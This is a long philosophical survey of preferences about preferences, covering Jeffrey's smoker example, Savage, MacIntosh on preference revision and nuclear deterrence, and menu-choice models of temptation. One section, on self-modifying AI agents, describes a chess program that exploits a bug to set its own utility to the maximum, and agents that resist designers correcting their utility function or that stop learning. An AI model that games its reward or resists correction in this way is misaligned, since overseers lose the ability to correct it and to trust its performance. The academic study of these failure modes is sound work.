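How entrenched a preference is also differs from how much the person wants to keep it. The smoker's preference for smoking over abstaining may be the hardest of all her preferences to change, and the one she would most like to lose. Under the model, ranking her preferences by how firmly she holds them implies that she will change all the others before this one, while ranking them by how much she wants to keep them implies that she should give this one up first. Only the second ranking expresses her second-order preferences, and she could not work it out from her ordering of smoking, gum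 and abstaining.

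## Putting preferences about preferences into the same ordering

Sen's meta-ranking gives the smoker two separate rankings, one of her options and one of her possible preferences. In "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974), Jeffrey proposed putting both into a single ordering. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, credits Jeffrey with the first formal illustration of a heavy smoker who would rather prefer abstaining. Bruckner later recommended putting Kara's wish to prefer spending in the same ordering as her preferences about money, and Jeffrey's method shows in detail how this could be done.

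### Preferences as propositions

We can think of each proposition in Jeffrey's ranking as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Some are options, because the agent can choose to make them true, but many are not. In a later chapter, *Decision*, Jeffrey points out that you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you cannot affect the weather.

The ranking goes by desirability, which is the value an agent expects if a proposition turns out to be true. Let P(w) be the probability the agent gives to world w, and u(w) the value she places on it. Then the desirability of a proposition X is

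des(X) = [sum of P(w) × u(w) over the worlds where X is true] ÷ P(X).

The desirability of X, written des(X), is the average value of the worlds where X is true, weighted by how probable they are. The agent prefers X to Y when des(X) is greater than des(Y).

Jeffrey introduced a connective, "pref", to write about preferences inside the theory. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, compares its grammar to that of the logician C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication, which joins two sentences to make a third. If A is "I abstain" and S is "I smoke", then "A pref S" is the sentence "I prefer abstaining to smoking". Because the result is a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "pref". The smoker's second-order preference is written (A pref S) pref (S pref A), and the grammar allows unlimited nesting.

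### A smoker in four worlds

Suppose a smoker is not quite sure what she prefers or what she will do today. Ignoring indifference, she has four possibilities to consider:

| World | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking and smokes | 0.70 | 4 |
| She prefers smoking and abstains | 0.10 | 0 |
| She prefers abstaining and smokes | 0.05 | 3 |
| She prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.15 | 6 |

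Each proposition is true in two of the worlds, so its desirability is easy to work out:

- Smoking: (0.70 × 4 + 0.05 × 3) ÷ 0.75 = 3.93
- Abstaining: (0.10 × 0 + 0.15 × 6) ÷ 0.25 = 3.60
- Preferring smoking: (0.70 × 4 + 0.10 × 0) ÷ 0.80 = 3.50
- Preferring abstaining: (0.05 × 3 + 0.15 × 6) ÷ 0.20 = 5.25

A smoker can prefer smoking to abstaining and also prefer that she preferred abstaining. One ordering can contain both preferences without contradiction because they compare different sets of worlds. The first compares worlds where she smokes with worlds where she abstains, and the second compares worlds where she prefers smoking with worlds where she prefers abstaining.

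"I prefer abstaining" scores highest of the four propositions, yet she is not irrational to smoke. In *Frameworks for preference* (1974), Jeffrey requires that whatever an agent chooses be among the highest-ranked of the things she takes to be her options. Smoking is an option for her, but preferring abstaining is not, because she can't simply choose to have that preference, even if she would welcome it as she would a sunny day.

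The table also shows that she wants to prefer abstaining only if that preference has a good enough chance of making her abstain, since smoking against her preference (3) is worse for her than smoking contentedly (4). If *q* is the probability that she would abstain given that she preferred to, preferring abstaining scores 3 + 3*q*, which beats 3.50 only if *q* is more than 1/6. In the table *q* is 3/4. Her second-order preference is therefore close to Frankfurt's second-order volitions.

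A contented smoker might give the four worlds the same probabilities as the first smoker but value them, from top to bottom, at 4, 4.5, 3 and 3. She likes having a taste for cigarettes and is a little proud when she goes without one. Smoking still scores 3.93 and abstaining 3.60, but preferring smoking scores 4.06 and preferring abstaining 3.00. Jeffrey's ordering therefore distinguishes two smokers who rank smoking and abstaining the same way.

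In *Decision*, Jeffrey counts a set of judgements as consistent if some assignment of probabilities and values makes all of them true. He uses the same method to refute inferences. For example, you can prefer A to B without preferring B's being false to A's being false. Jeffrey describes a man who prefers death to dishonour and means to kill himself if dishonoured. With Jeffrey's numbers, being dead scores 0.5 and being dishonoured −2.9, but not being dead scores 6.8 and not being dishonoured only 5.5. By this standard, the four-world table proves that the conflicted smoker's attitudes are consistent, and the contented smoker's values prove the same for hers. So this logic alone doesn't let us deduce a second-order preference from a first-order one. Rationality may require more than consistency, since there is an argument that a rational agent must prefer the preferences it already has.

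### Making the worlds fit the preferences

The arithmetic in the proof so far would be the same if we replaced "she prefers abstaining" with "it is raining" throughout the table. For the rows to be about preferences, "A pref S" must be true in exactly those worlds where the smoker's own desirabilities put abstaining above smoking.

We can arrange this by letting her probabilities differ from world to world. In the two worlds where she prefers smoking, she has the probabilities in the table. In the other two, suppose she has the same values but gives the four worlds probabilities of 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.60. Smoking then scores 3.67 and abstaining 5.14, so she prefers abstaining there. In this version, the smoker she is differs from the smoker she would like to be in what she believes about herself, but we could also have changed her values.

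In all four worlds of this model, she prefers to prefer abstaining, because preferring abstaining scores 5.57 against 2.67 even with the new probabilities. She is therefore certain that she has this second-order preference. To ask whether she is glad to have it, we need worlds in which she lacks it. Two acts, two first-order preferences and two second-order preferences make eight combinations, and each further order doubles the number. The notation allows preferences of any order, but an agent who has them must be able to tell all these possibilities apart and have opinions about how likely and how good each one is.

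### Where Savage would put her preferences

Savage's theory has no equally natural place for preferences about preferences. His states are things the agent doesn't control and may be uncertain about, and his outcomes are what she ultimately cares about. The smoker's preferences seem to be both states and outcomes.

Suppose we treat her preferences as states, one in which she prefers smoking and one in which she prefers abstaining. She also cares what attitude she smokes with, so the outcomes must include her preferences too, which makes each of the table's four rows an outcome. With four outcomes and two states, there are 4 × 4 = 16 acts. Only four make sense: smoking in both states, abstaining in both, doing what she prefers, and doing the opposite. Each of the other 12 assigns at least one state an outcome that is impossible in it, but she has to rank these acts too, under what John Broome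 called the rectangular field assumption.

Even a full ranking of the 16 acts would not directly express her second-order preference, because that preference compares two states. The obvious way to compare states in Savage's theory is through constant acts, which yield the same outcome in every state. But the constant act that yields "she prefers abstaining and abstains" is one of the 12 impossible acts.

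Another difficulty arises if what she does today affects what she will prefer tomorrow, because Savage's axioms are plausible only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit smoking. How long she lives matters to her decision, but it cannot be a state because it depends on whether she quits. Savage would have to use her body's tendency to react to smoking instead. Similarly, he could replace tomorrow's preferences with her tendency to acquire a taste for whatever she does. With enough work, a modeller could describe many of the smoker's decisions this way, including whether to take a drug that changes her tastes. But the model would have to use these tendencies in place of her preferences, so it could not rank the preferences directly.

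Jeffrey avoids these contortions in *Frameworks for preference* by treating the human agent as part of nature. Her acts are then part of the states of nature, and her preferences can be too. The probabilities in his formula are conditional on the proposition she is evaluating, so they may depend on what she does.

The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, is that the agent seems to assess her own acts from a third-person perspective. "I smoke" is one more state of affairs that she finds more or less probable and more or less welcome. This is an odd way to think about what to do, but a more natural way to think about one's own preferences, which people often discover and regret as facts about themselves.

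### A smoker who knows what she wants

The smoker in the table gives a probability of 0.20 to preferring abstaining, even though she prefers smoking. Jeffrey's theory needs some uncertainty of this kind. His ordering includes only propositions with a probability above zero, and the formula for desirability divides by that probability. If she were certain that she preferred smoking, "I prefer abstaining" would have a probability of zero and no desirability, so she could not rank it against anything. She would then have no second-order preference about smoking, even if she complained bitterly about her tastes.

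Even a very small doubt about whether she prefers smoking is enough. Suppose we cut the probability that she prefers abstaining from 20% to 0.2% and keep the proportions within each preference the same. Preferring abstaining still scores 5.25 and preferring smoking 3.50, but abstaining falls from 3.60 to 0.07, while smoking rises slightly to 4.00. Her second-order preference is unchanged, and her first-order preference for smoking is now much stronger.

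Putting dates on the propositions is more realistic. An agent may know exactly what she prefers today and still be unsure what she will prefer next year, so she can rank next year's possible preferences without doubting today's. This works for someone who hopes to change, but less well for someone who regrets her current preference and thinks she is stuck with it, because her regret compares her actual situation with one she is sure does not obtain.

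A related problem is that the axioms allow her to be wrong about her own preferences. If we raise the value of the best world in the original table from 6 to 7, abstaining scores 4.20 and ranks above smoking. She now prefers abstaining, but still thinks it 80% likely that she prefers smoking. People can be wrong about themselves, so a theory of human beings should perhaps allow this. But if "pref" is to match the agent's actual ranking, we have to add an assumption about self-knowledge, like the one in the model with different probabilities in different worlds.

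### Good news about oneself

Abstaining did so well in that last example partly because it would be good news about what she prefers. The probability that she prefers abstaining is 0.15 ÷ 0.25 = 60% if she abstains, but only 0.05 ÷ 0.75, or about 7%, if she smokes.

We can exclude the act's value as evidence about her preference by assuming that today's act has no effect on that preference, and averaging over the two preferences at their present probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the original table, smoking then scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8, and abstaining scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The gap is 2.6, compared with 0.33 by Jeffrey's formula. When the best world is worth 7, abstaining rises only to 1.4, so this method still favors smoking, while Jeffrey's formula favors abstaining. If she followed Jeffrey's formula in that case, she would spend a day wanting a cigarette in order to get evidence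 that she didn't want one.

Abstaining for the sake of the preference would be sensible if abstaining helped to create it, as it may over months. But the formula contains only conditional probabilities, which may be the same whether the act produces the preference or merely indicates it. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey meant his original system to handle, without using causal concepts, states that depend on acts.

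Jeffrey came to take the problem seriously. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to consider that a gene might incline people to smoke and separately give them cancer. Jeffrey discusses this hypothesis in *Decision*. If it is true, smoking indicates a higher risk of cancer but doesn't cause it. In Jeffrey's example, a smoker thinks there is a 30% chance that she has the bad version of the gene. Her probability of cancer is 9.3% if she continues smoking and 2.5% if she quits, so quitting scores 1.8 points higher. Yet if she knew which version she had, continuing would score higher, by 4.2 points with the bad version and by 4.96 with the good one.

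His remedy in the second edition of his book was ratifiability. Roughly, an option is ratifiable if an agent who had finally decided on it would find no other option better. Assume that once our smoker has decided, acting gives her no further evidence about her preferences, and that she can still fail to carry out her decision. If she has decided to abstain, she thinks it 60% likely that she prefers abstaining, so abstaining is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 and smoking 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. If she has decided to smoke, she finds smoking worth 3.93 and abstaining 0.40. Both decisions are therefore ratifiable, so ratifiability does not settle what she should do.

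In *Decision*, Jeffrey instead doubts that cases like Fisher's are genuine decisions. When someone is making up her mind, he argues, the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed while the probabilities of the acts change. A smoker who accepts Fisher's hypothesis is trying to find out how her mind is already made up. He adds that ordinary deliberation may be like this too, because "What do I really want to do?" is often a question about what sort of person you are. For the smoker in the four worlds, it is a question about which row she is in. If she started abstaining just to improve the odds, her abstaining would presumably no longer mean a 60% chance that she preferred to abstain.

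The same trouble affects the score of the preference itself. Suppose she learns that losing the taste for cigarettes can be an early symptom of liver disease. A preference for abstaining would then be worse news, and its score may fall below 3.50, although the preference would do her no harm and she still wishes she had it. We can recover her wish by comparing only worlds in which she is healthy, but we have to know what to hold fixed. If a pill changed her preference, the score of 5.25 might instead be too high. That score assumes she would abstain three times out of four if she preferred to, and a preference that came from a pill might not move her so reliably.

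### What her ordering leaves open

Even this richer ordering may fail to determine what the smoker believes about herself. Under Bolker's theorem, a second set of probabilities and values fits it equally well:

| World | Probability | Value | Alternative probability | Alternative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking and smokes | 0.70 | 4 | 0.7210 | 3.88 |
| Prefers smoking and abstains | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0230 | 0 |
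| Prefers abstaining and smokes | 0.05 | 3 | 0.0415 | 3.61 |
| Prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.15 | 6 | 0.2145 | 4.20 |

To get the alternative numbers, multiply each probability by 0.2*u* + 0.23, where *u* is the world's original value, and divide the value by the same amount. A proposition with a desirability of *d* then has a desirability of *d* ÷ (0.2*d* + 0.23). This rises whenever *d* does, so every proposition keeps its place in the ordering. (The theorem also requires that each row be divisible into ever finer possibilities, say by the results of coin tosses, but this makes no difference to the calculation.)

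On the original numbers, the smoker thinks she is twice as likely to abstain against her preference as to smoke against it. On the alternative numbers, she thinks she is about half as likely. These are different views of her own willpower, and we cannot tell from her ordering which she holds. The philosopher James Joyce does not regard this as a defect, because he sees no reason why preferences should reveal all of a person's beliefs. If we add her judgements about which propositions are more probable, the numbers become unique under suitable conditions. The sufficiency principle allows a theory to include beliefs as well as preferences, and this case requires both.

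Her second-order preference also gets no authority from the numbers. Two women could fit the original table exactly, and so give preferring to abstain the same score of 5.25, even if one thinks her wish to prefer it expresses what she cares about and the other thinks the wish is really her mother's.

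## Whether a rational agent must prefer the preferences it has

By Jeffrey's standard, a smoker can consistently prefer smoking and wish she preferred abstaining. In 2018 the philosopher Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued, from assumptions he considered plausible, that even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If he is right, Jeffrey's model cannot describe the unwilling addict, because it gives the addict a combination of preferences that no minimally rational person could have.

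### Why preferences recommend themselves

Suppose an agent values option A at 1 and option B at 0, and must choose between them tomorrow. Tonight someone offers her a pill that would reverse her preference. She will choose A if she refuses the pill and B if she takes it. She would be content with B tomorrow, but she refuses the pill because she has to decide tonight, when she still values A more than B.

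Three premises are enough to turn this example into a general argument for a conclusion like Pérez Carballo's:

1. The agent judges her possible preferences by the values and beliefs she has now.
2. She cares which preferences she has only because of the choices they would lead her to make.
3. She will choose by whatever preferences she has at the time, and she knows this.

From any set of options she might face, her present ordering would lead her to one that is best by her present values. Any other ordering would lead her to an option that is equally good by those values, or worse. An ordering that might lead her to a worse option therefore scores lower than her own, and one that would always lead to equally good choices ties with it. So she only has to find her own preferences at least as good as any others.

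With more than two options, the same reasoning ranks all the alternatives to her ordering. Suppose a smoker values smoking at 4, chewing gum at 2 and abstaining at 0, and is equally likely to face each of the three pairs. Her own ordering would get her 4, 4 and 2, an average of 3.33. The reverse ordering would get her 2, 0 and 0, an average of 0.67. Each comparison that an ordering reverses lowers her average by the difference in value between the two options, multiplied by her chance of facing that choice. Nana Noumi and colleagues left open how much weight each disagreement between two orderings should get. For an agent who meets the three premises, the weight is this product.

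### Wanting a preference for its effects or for its own sake

The second premise can fail because a preference has effects besides the choices it leads to. Suppose someone will pay the agent to reverse her preference between A and B, and the payment is worth *r* to her. Taking the pill now scores 0 + *r*, and refusing it scores 1, so she should take it if *r* is more than 1. If the payment is worth 1.5, she takes the pill, collects the money and chooses B. She wants the new preference only for the money. If the payer gave her the money unconditionally, she would refuse the pill, choose A and end up with 2.5.

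The premise can also fail because the agent cares about the preference itself. Another agent might get no payment but attach a value of 1.5 to being someone who prefers B. The arithmetic is the same, so she takes the pill too. To tell the two agents apart, we have to change the facts. If the payment is cancelled, the agent who wanted the money again compares 0 with 1 and refuses the pill, but the other agent still has the same reason to take it.

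People seem to care about their preferences in this second way. A man visits his father in hospital every Sunday because he thinks he ought to, and he wishes he wanted to go. He would visit just as often if he wanted to, so his wish has nothing to do with his choices. He may hope his father would notice the difference, which would be an effect of the new preference, but he might have the same wish if his father were unconscious.

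The smoker in Jeffrey's four worlds also breaks the second premise. Abstaining is worth 6 to her if she prefers abstaining and 0 if she doesn't, so she cares about her preference as well as what she does. Suppose instead that smoking was worth 4 to her and abstaining 0, whichever she preferred. With the same probabilities, preferring smoking would still score 3.50, but preferring abstaining would fall from 5.25 to 1.00. She would then be glad to prefer smoking, just as the argument predicts. (She does not always act on her preferences, which breaks the third premise too, but this makes no difference here. The argument needs only that preferring an option makes her more likely to choose it.)

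We cannot tell from her values why she cares which preference she has. Abstaining may be miserable with a craving and pleasant without one, in which case she wants a preference for abstaining because of its effects. Or she may be ashamed of wanting cigarettes.

An argument from these premises therefore refutes Jeffrey's model only if the second premise is part of minimal rationality, and it is hard to see why it should be. If people may want anything as long as their wants are consistent, then the man in the hospital may want to be a more loving son, and a theory that rules this out requires more than minimal rationality.

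A defender of the argument can better reply that if the smoker cares about her preferences, then "abstains and prefers to" and "abstains and would prefer not to" are different outcomes, and we should apply the argument to her values for all four worlds. She has no reason, by those values, to want different values, since they could only lead her to worlds she now ranks lower. This seems right, and it is compatible with her wish, because she can want to change which act she prefers without wanting to change what she ultimately values, as in the version of the model where only her beliefs about herself differed between worlds.

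Those who accept the second premise can still describe the unwilling addict without saying that he disprefers a preference he has. They can say that he prefers abstaining and is content to prefer it, but that a craving overpowers him. Or they can distinguish his preferences by time. This evening he prefers to take the drug tonight and abstain from tomorrow on, but he expects to prefer the drug again tomorrow. He then has a reason to want tomorrow's preferences to match his present preferences about tomorrow. Both descriptions fit some addicts, but neither fits the smoker who knows what she prefers at this moment and regrets it.

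### When other people respond to what we want

Even when nobody offers to pay us to change our preferences, we can benefit from changing them, because other people often treat us differently depending on what we want. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh argued in the early 1990s that in such cases a rational agent should change her preferences.

MacIntosh's 1991 paper on the prisoner's dilemma begins with a proposal by the philosopher David Gauthier. Suppose Ann and Ben can see each other's characters before they choose. Gauthier thought each should adopt a disposition to cooperate with people who share it, because they will then both cooperate and get 3 each instead of 1. He also thought it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt.

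MacIntosh objected that Ann's preferences have not changed. Once Ben has judged her character and decided to cooperate, her disposition can no longer influence him. She gets 3 if she keeps it and 4 if she drops it and defects, so her reason for adopting the disposition is now a reason to drop it. Ben can foresee this. A disposition she can't drop may make her cooperate, but it gives her no reason to. MacIntosh's solution was that Ann should come to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences, so that she won't want to defect when the time comes.

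Under the general test he proposed, a set of preferences is rational only if no other set would do more to bring about what the first set ranks highly. In our pill example, the agent's preference for A passes this test when there is no payment but fails when the payment is worth 1.5.

*Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) examines Gauthier's solution to the deterrence dilemma. The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimise harm to everyone. Her enemy is likely to attack unless he sees that she would retaliate. But retaliating after an attack would only kill more people, so a leader who wants to minimise harm would not do it, and her enemy knows this.

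Suppose an attack has a value of −10, retaliation adds another −8, and the chance of an attack is 50% if she would not retaliate and 10% if she would. If she keeps her present preferences, her expected value is 0.5 × −10 = −5. If she comes to prefer retaliating after an attack, it is 0.1 × −18 = −1.8. Becoming someone who would retaliate is therefore better by the values of someone who hates harm.

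*Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (MacIntosh, 1992) argued that an agent who hopes to deter attacks by threatening retaliation must want retaliation for its own sake. If she wanted it only as a way to prevent attacks, she would stop wanting it as soon as an attack came, and the threat would be empty. She therefore has an instrumental reason to adopt a non-instrumental preference. She should also make this preference as narrow as she can. Retaliating against someone whom no threat could have deterred does harm for no benefit, so MacIntosh recommended a preference for retaliating only against attackers who could have been deterred.

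If the attack comes anyway, she should drop the new preference by her old values, but she no longer has them. By her new values she should keep it, because dropping it would lead her to hold her fire, which she now ranks below retaliating. The three premises apply to her after the change as they did before it, so her new preferences also give her reason to keep them. The fact that an agent prefers its own preferences is therefore no evidence that they are good.

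Gauthier, David Lewis and Gregory Kavka had all considered and rejected this way out of the dilemma. One obvious doubt is whether anyone can come to want something because wanting it would benefit them. In a puzzle of Kavka's, someone will give you a million dollars tonight if by then you want to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you sick for a while. You needn't drink it. Most people would find it hard to want the drink for that reason. MacIntosh thought that a rational agent's preferences might change as soon as she saw the advantage of changing them, much as beliefs change with new evidence. But evidence bears on whether a belief is true, while the million dollars has no bearing on whether the poison is worth drinking. His fallback is more convincing. People can arrange to change what they want through conditioning, hypnotherapy or the company they keep, and this is enough for his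 claim that such a change can be rational.

### Getting what one used to want

MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, asked whether getting what you used to want counts as success after your preferences change. Suppose you have no marbles and want as many as possible. I have plenty and am tired of guarding them, so I offer you 5 if you come to want exactly 5. You should accept, because you will get 5 instead of 0 and will be satisfied with them.

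Now suppose I will give you 5 marbles only if you come to hate marbles. Changing still scores 5 by your present preferences, and not changing scores 0. But you will no longer want any marbles when I force them on you. If each unwanted marble counts as −1, changing scores −5 by your new preferences.

MacIntosh argued that you should still change, because rational choice aims at what you prefer when choosing. His main evidence is that people care about what happens after they die. A father buys life insurance so that his family will not be poor. He will be dead when they need the money, so he will no longer want them to be secure. If satisfying a preference counted only when the person still had it, the purchase would make no sense. Even if he buys the insurance for his own peace of mind, it gives him that only because he already cares what happens to his family after his death.

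This is a good argument that people can rationally aim at things they will no longer want when they get them, but it doesn't show that they may ignore their future preferences. MacIntosh discusses someone who wants to spend all his money on films now and expects to wish at fifty that he had bought a house. He argues that anyone who counted both preferences as reasons would have to rank films above the house and the house above films. That doesn't follow, since the person could give each preference some weight and arrive at one consistent ranking. MacIntosh's stronger point is that the idea of taking means to one's ends doesn't explain why a person should care now about wants he doesn't yet have. Many people do care, and MacIntosh can say that they have a present preference for satisfying their later ones.

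Some preferences cannot be satisfied if the agent abandons them. A woman who wants to be enjoying the sea in ten years will not get what she wants if she stops liking the sea. MacIntosh accepts this, but he denies that all preferences include a wish to keep them. If they did, and the wish was always at least as strong as the agent's other preferences, no one would ever gain by changing their preferences.

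MacIntosh also considers the objection that an agent is her current preferences, so changing them would end her existence instead of serving her aims. This is close to the identity version of the sufficiency principle. He imagines Christ adopting the preferences of Dr Strangelove to prevent an attack by the evil empire. Strangelove is the scientist in Kubrick's film about nuclear war, and in MacIntosh's telling he loves violence when provoked. MacIntosh thinks Christ would still be Christ after the change, because his new values grew out of his old ones through reasoning, but not if someone had wiped his brain and forced the same values on him. If this is right, a person's current ordering cannot determine who she is, because two people could have reached the same ordering in these two ways.

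### Agents that can rewrite what they want

Researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the same question mathematically, because a program might be able to change its own code. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that, at each step, acts in the world and chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, it chooses its next policy, the rule that selects its actions. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up, multiplying each by γ once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

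Whether the agent wants to change its preferences depends on whether it scores later events by its present utility function or by the one it will have at the time. It also depends on whether the agent foresees that the change would alter its later choices. We can apply these possibilities to the agent that values A at 1 and B at 0, and give it the extra option of valuing everything at 10.

| Change made now | Actual later choice | Present utility, effect foreseen | Present utility, effect not foreseen | Future utility |
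|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse A and B | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Value everything at 10 | A or B | 1 or 0 | 1 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues call an agent "hedonistic" if it scores the future by its future utility function. Its best action is to give itself a utility function that rates every outcome as perfect. They imagine a chess program that finds a bug in its interface and exploits it to set its utility to 1 whatever happens on the board. If the program had been averaging 0.6 per step, its expected discounted total with γ = 0.9 rises from 6 to 10, and it has no further reason to play well. This agent violates the first of our three premises because it doesn't judge possible preferences by its present values.

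An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but has not grasped the third premise, so it fails to foresee how changing that function would affect its choices. It expects to go on choosing A even after reversing its preference, so all three changes look equally good to it, and it may damage itself by accident.

A "realistic" agent judges a change to itself by its present utility function and foresees the change's effects. If it starts by choosing optimally, every policy it later adopts will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as those it would have chosen without any change. A policy that would choose worse after some possible observation scores lower than the present policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. An optimal agent takes the highest-scoring option, so it would not adopt the worse policy. The same reasoning applies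 at every later step.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by Bill Hibbard, had already proved a similar result for agents that change themselves only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. Their realistic agent may break ties arbitrarily, so it may well change itself, for example to compute faster, but none of its changes make its actual choices worse by its original utility function. They admit that the agent's success by this standard is nearly a tautology, since the standard is what it maximises. The theorem is more useful for showing which assumptions the result depends on.

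One assumption that Everitt and colleagues make, mainly for technical reasons, is that neither the agent's utility nor its expectations about the world depend on the changes it makes to itself. This serves the same purpose as our second premise. It excludes deterrence, where the enemy responds to a change in the leader's preferences, and the smoker in the four worlds, who cares about her preferences directly. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent could be designed to dislike changing itself, but they argue that this is unnecessary because an ordinary utility function already gives a realistic agent a reason to avoid harmful changes.

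The result has drawbacks. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake. If they meant its utility function to change as it learned more about what to value, it will want to stop learning, because a better-informed successor with different values would make worse choices by the agent's present standards.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

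The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best option. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption. It compares agents whose decisions may fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε with agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs or values.

For the imperfect choosers, the worst possible loss from step *t* onwards, measured at that step, is about ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹, up to the most the agent can lose. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.10 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and the maximum of 10 by step 67. The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A change that would ruin everything from step 67 onwards is a loss of less than 0.01 when measured at the first step, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size may make it.

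The other agents' losses do not grow this way. An agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 loses at most 2 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It keeps choosing perfectly by its slightly wrong values and has no reason to make them worse.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. But they show that wanting to keep one's preferences is not enough to keep them. A person who cares much less about the distant future than about today might make the same mistake, for instance by taking a job that she knows will slowly change what she cares about.

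### An ordering of outcomes alone

If an agent's ordering ranks only outcomes, and those outcomes don't include facts about its own preferences, the ordering can't represent wanting a preference for its own sake. If the agent judges possible changes to its ordering by the ordering it has now, it can have only instrumental reasons to make them. It may take a pill that changes its preferences because someone will pay it, or because its enemies would be more afraid of it, but it can't regret a preference that serves its other preferences well.

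If the ordering ranks preferences too, as Jeffrey's does, the man who visits his father can wish that he wanted to go. An agent that cared only about outcomes other than its own preferences might also take a pill to make itself want to go, if the visits would then cheer the father up. But it would have no reason to take the pill if the father were unconscious and the visits were certain to happen anyway.

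## Models that rank menus and acts of choosing

A smoker who wishes she preferred abstaining can sometimes act on that wish before a craving starts. She can leave her cigarettes at home or spend the evening with friends who don't smoke. Either step changes the set of options she will later choose from, which economists call a menu. If she prefers a menu that contains only abstaining to one that also contains smoking, we learn something about her that we could not learn by watching her choose whether to smoke.

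Economists have built several models on rankings of menus. Ji's model extends this approach to acts of choosing, each consisting of an option and the menu it came from.

### What a choice of menu can reveal

*Temptation* (Lipman and Pesendorfer, 2011) describes someone who struggles to control how many calories she eats. At the table she picks the high-calorie meal, just like someone who simply enjoys such meals. But she avoids menus that include high-calorie meals, which the other person has no reason to do.

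In 1955, R. H. Strotz modelled a person who knows that her tastes will change between planning and acting. Suppose that in the morning a dieter values a salad at 5 and a burger at 3, but knows that by lunchtime she will want the burger more. She judges each restaurant by the morning value of the meal she expects to order there. A restaurant that serves only salad scores 5, and one that serves both scores 3, because she will order the burger. She would therefore walk farther to reach the restaurant that serves only salad.

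David Kreps supplied the framework that later models use, in which a person first chooses a menu and then chooses an option from it. His 1979 paper was about people who want more options because they are unsure what they will want later. Suppose a diner is equally likely to want fish or pasta tonight, and the dish she wants will be worth 4 to her and the other 0. A menu with one dish is worth 2 on average, while a menu with both is worth 4.

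Kreps also stated a condition that holds for people with neither concern. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then adding B's options to A makes A neither better nor worse. Such a person judges every menu by its best option, so we can work out her ranking of menus from her ranking of options.

Menus matter because a person's actions don't reveal the plans she abandoned. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, note that behavioural economists therefore look for "smoking guns", such as people going to trouble or expense to limit their own future actions. This method finds only people who foresee their change of taste. A naive dieter goes to a restaurant that serves both salads and burgers, expecting to order a salad, and then orders a burger. She ranks restaurants the same way as someone who has never been tempted by a burger.

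### The cost of resisting

Strotz's dieter always gives in. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, wanted to include people who are tempted and resist. In their model, the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum is taken over all the options in A. The commitment utility, u, shows how the person ranks options when she can commit herself to one in advance. The temptation utility, v, shows how strongly each option tempts her when the time comes. She chooses the option with the highest sum of the two. If that option is less tempting than some other option on the menu, the difference in v is what it costs her to resist.

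Let the salad have a u of 5 and a v of 0, and the burger a u of 3 and a v of 1. The three possible menus then have these values:

- Salad alone: (5 + 0) − 0 = 5
- Burger alone: (3 + 1) − 1 = 3
- Both: the larger of 5 + 0 and 3 + 1, minus 1, which is 4

When both are on the menu, she orders the salad, because 5 is more than 4. But she is worse off by 1 than if the restaurant had served only salad, and this loss is the cost of self-control.

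If the burger's v rises to 4, its sum becomes 7, so she orders it, and the menu of both is worth 7 − 4 = 3, the same as the burger alone. While the burger's v is below 2, she still eats the salad, but each increase in temptation makes the menu of both worse for her. Above 2, she gives in and orders the burger, and further increases don't change the menu's value.

We can therefore read her condition from how she ranks the menus:

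| Ranking of menus | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Salad alone is as good as both, and both are better than burger alone | The burger does not tempt her |
| Salad alone is better than both, and both are better than burger alone | She is tempted and resists |
| Salad alone is better than both, and both are as good as burger alone | She is tempted and gives in |

No ranking of meals can represent the middle row, because she eats the same salad in either restaurant but values the two visits differently. The model predicts that some people will restrict their options even when they expect to resist temptation. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, looked for such people in a laboratory.

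The interpretation in the middle row also assumes that she knows what she will do. If she ranks the menus as that row describes and then orders the burger, she must have valued having the salad available even though she was not going to eat it. Lipman and Pesendorfer interpret this as self-deception, which an observer can detect only by watching her choose both the restaurant and the meal.

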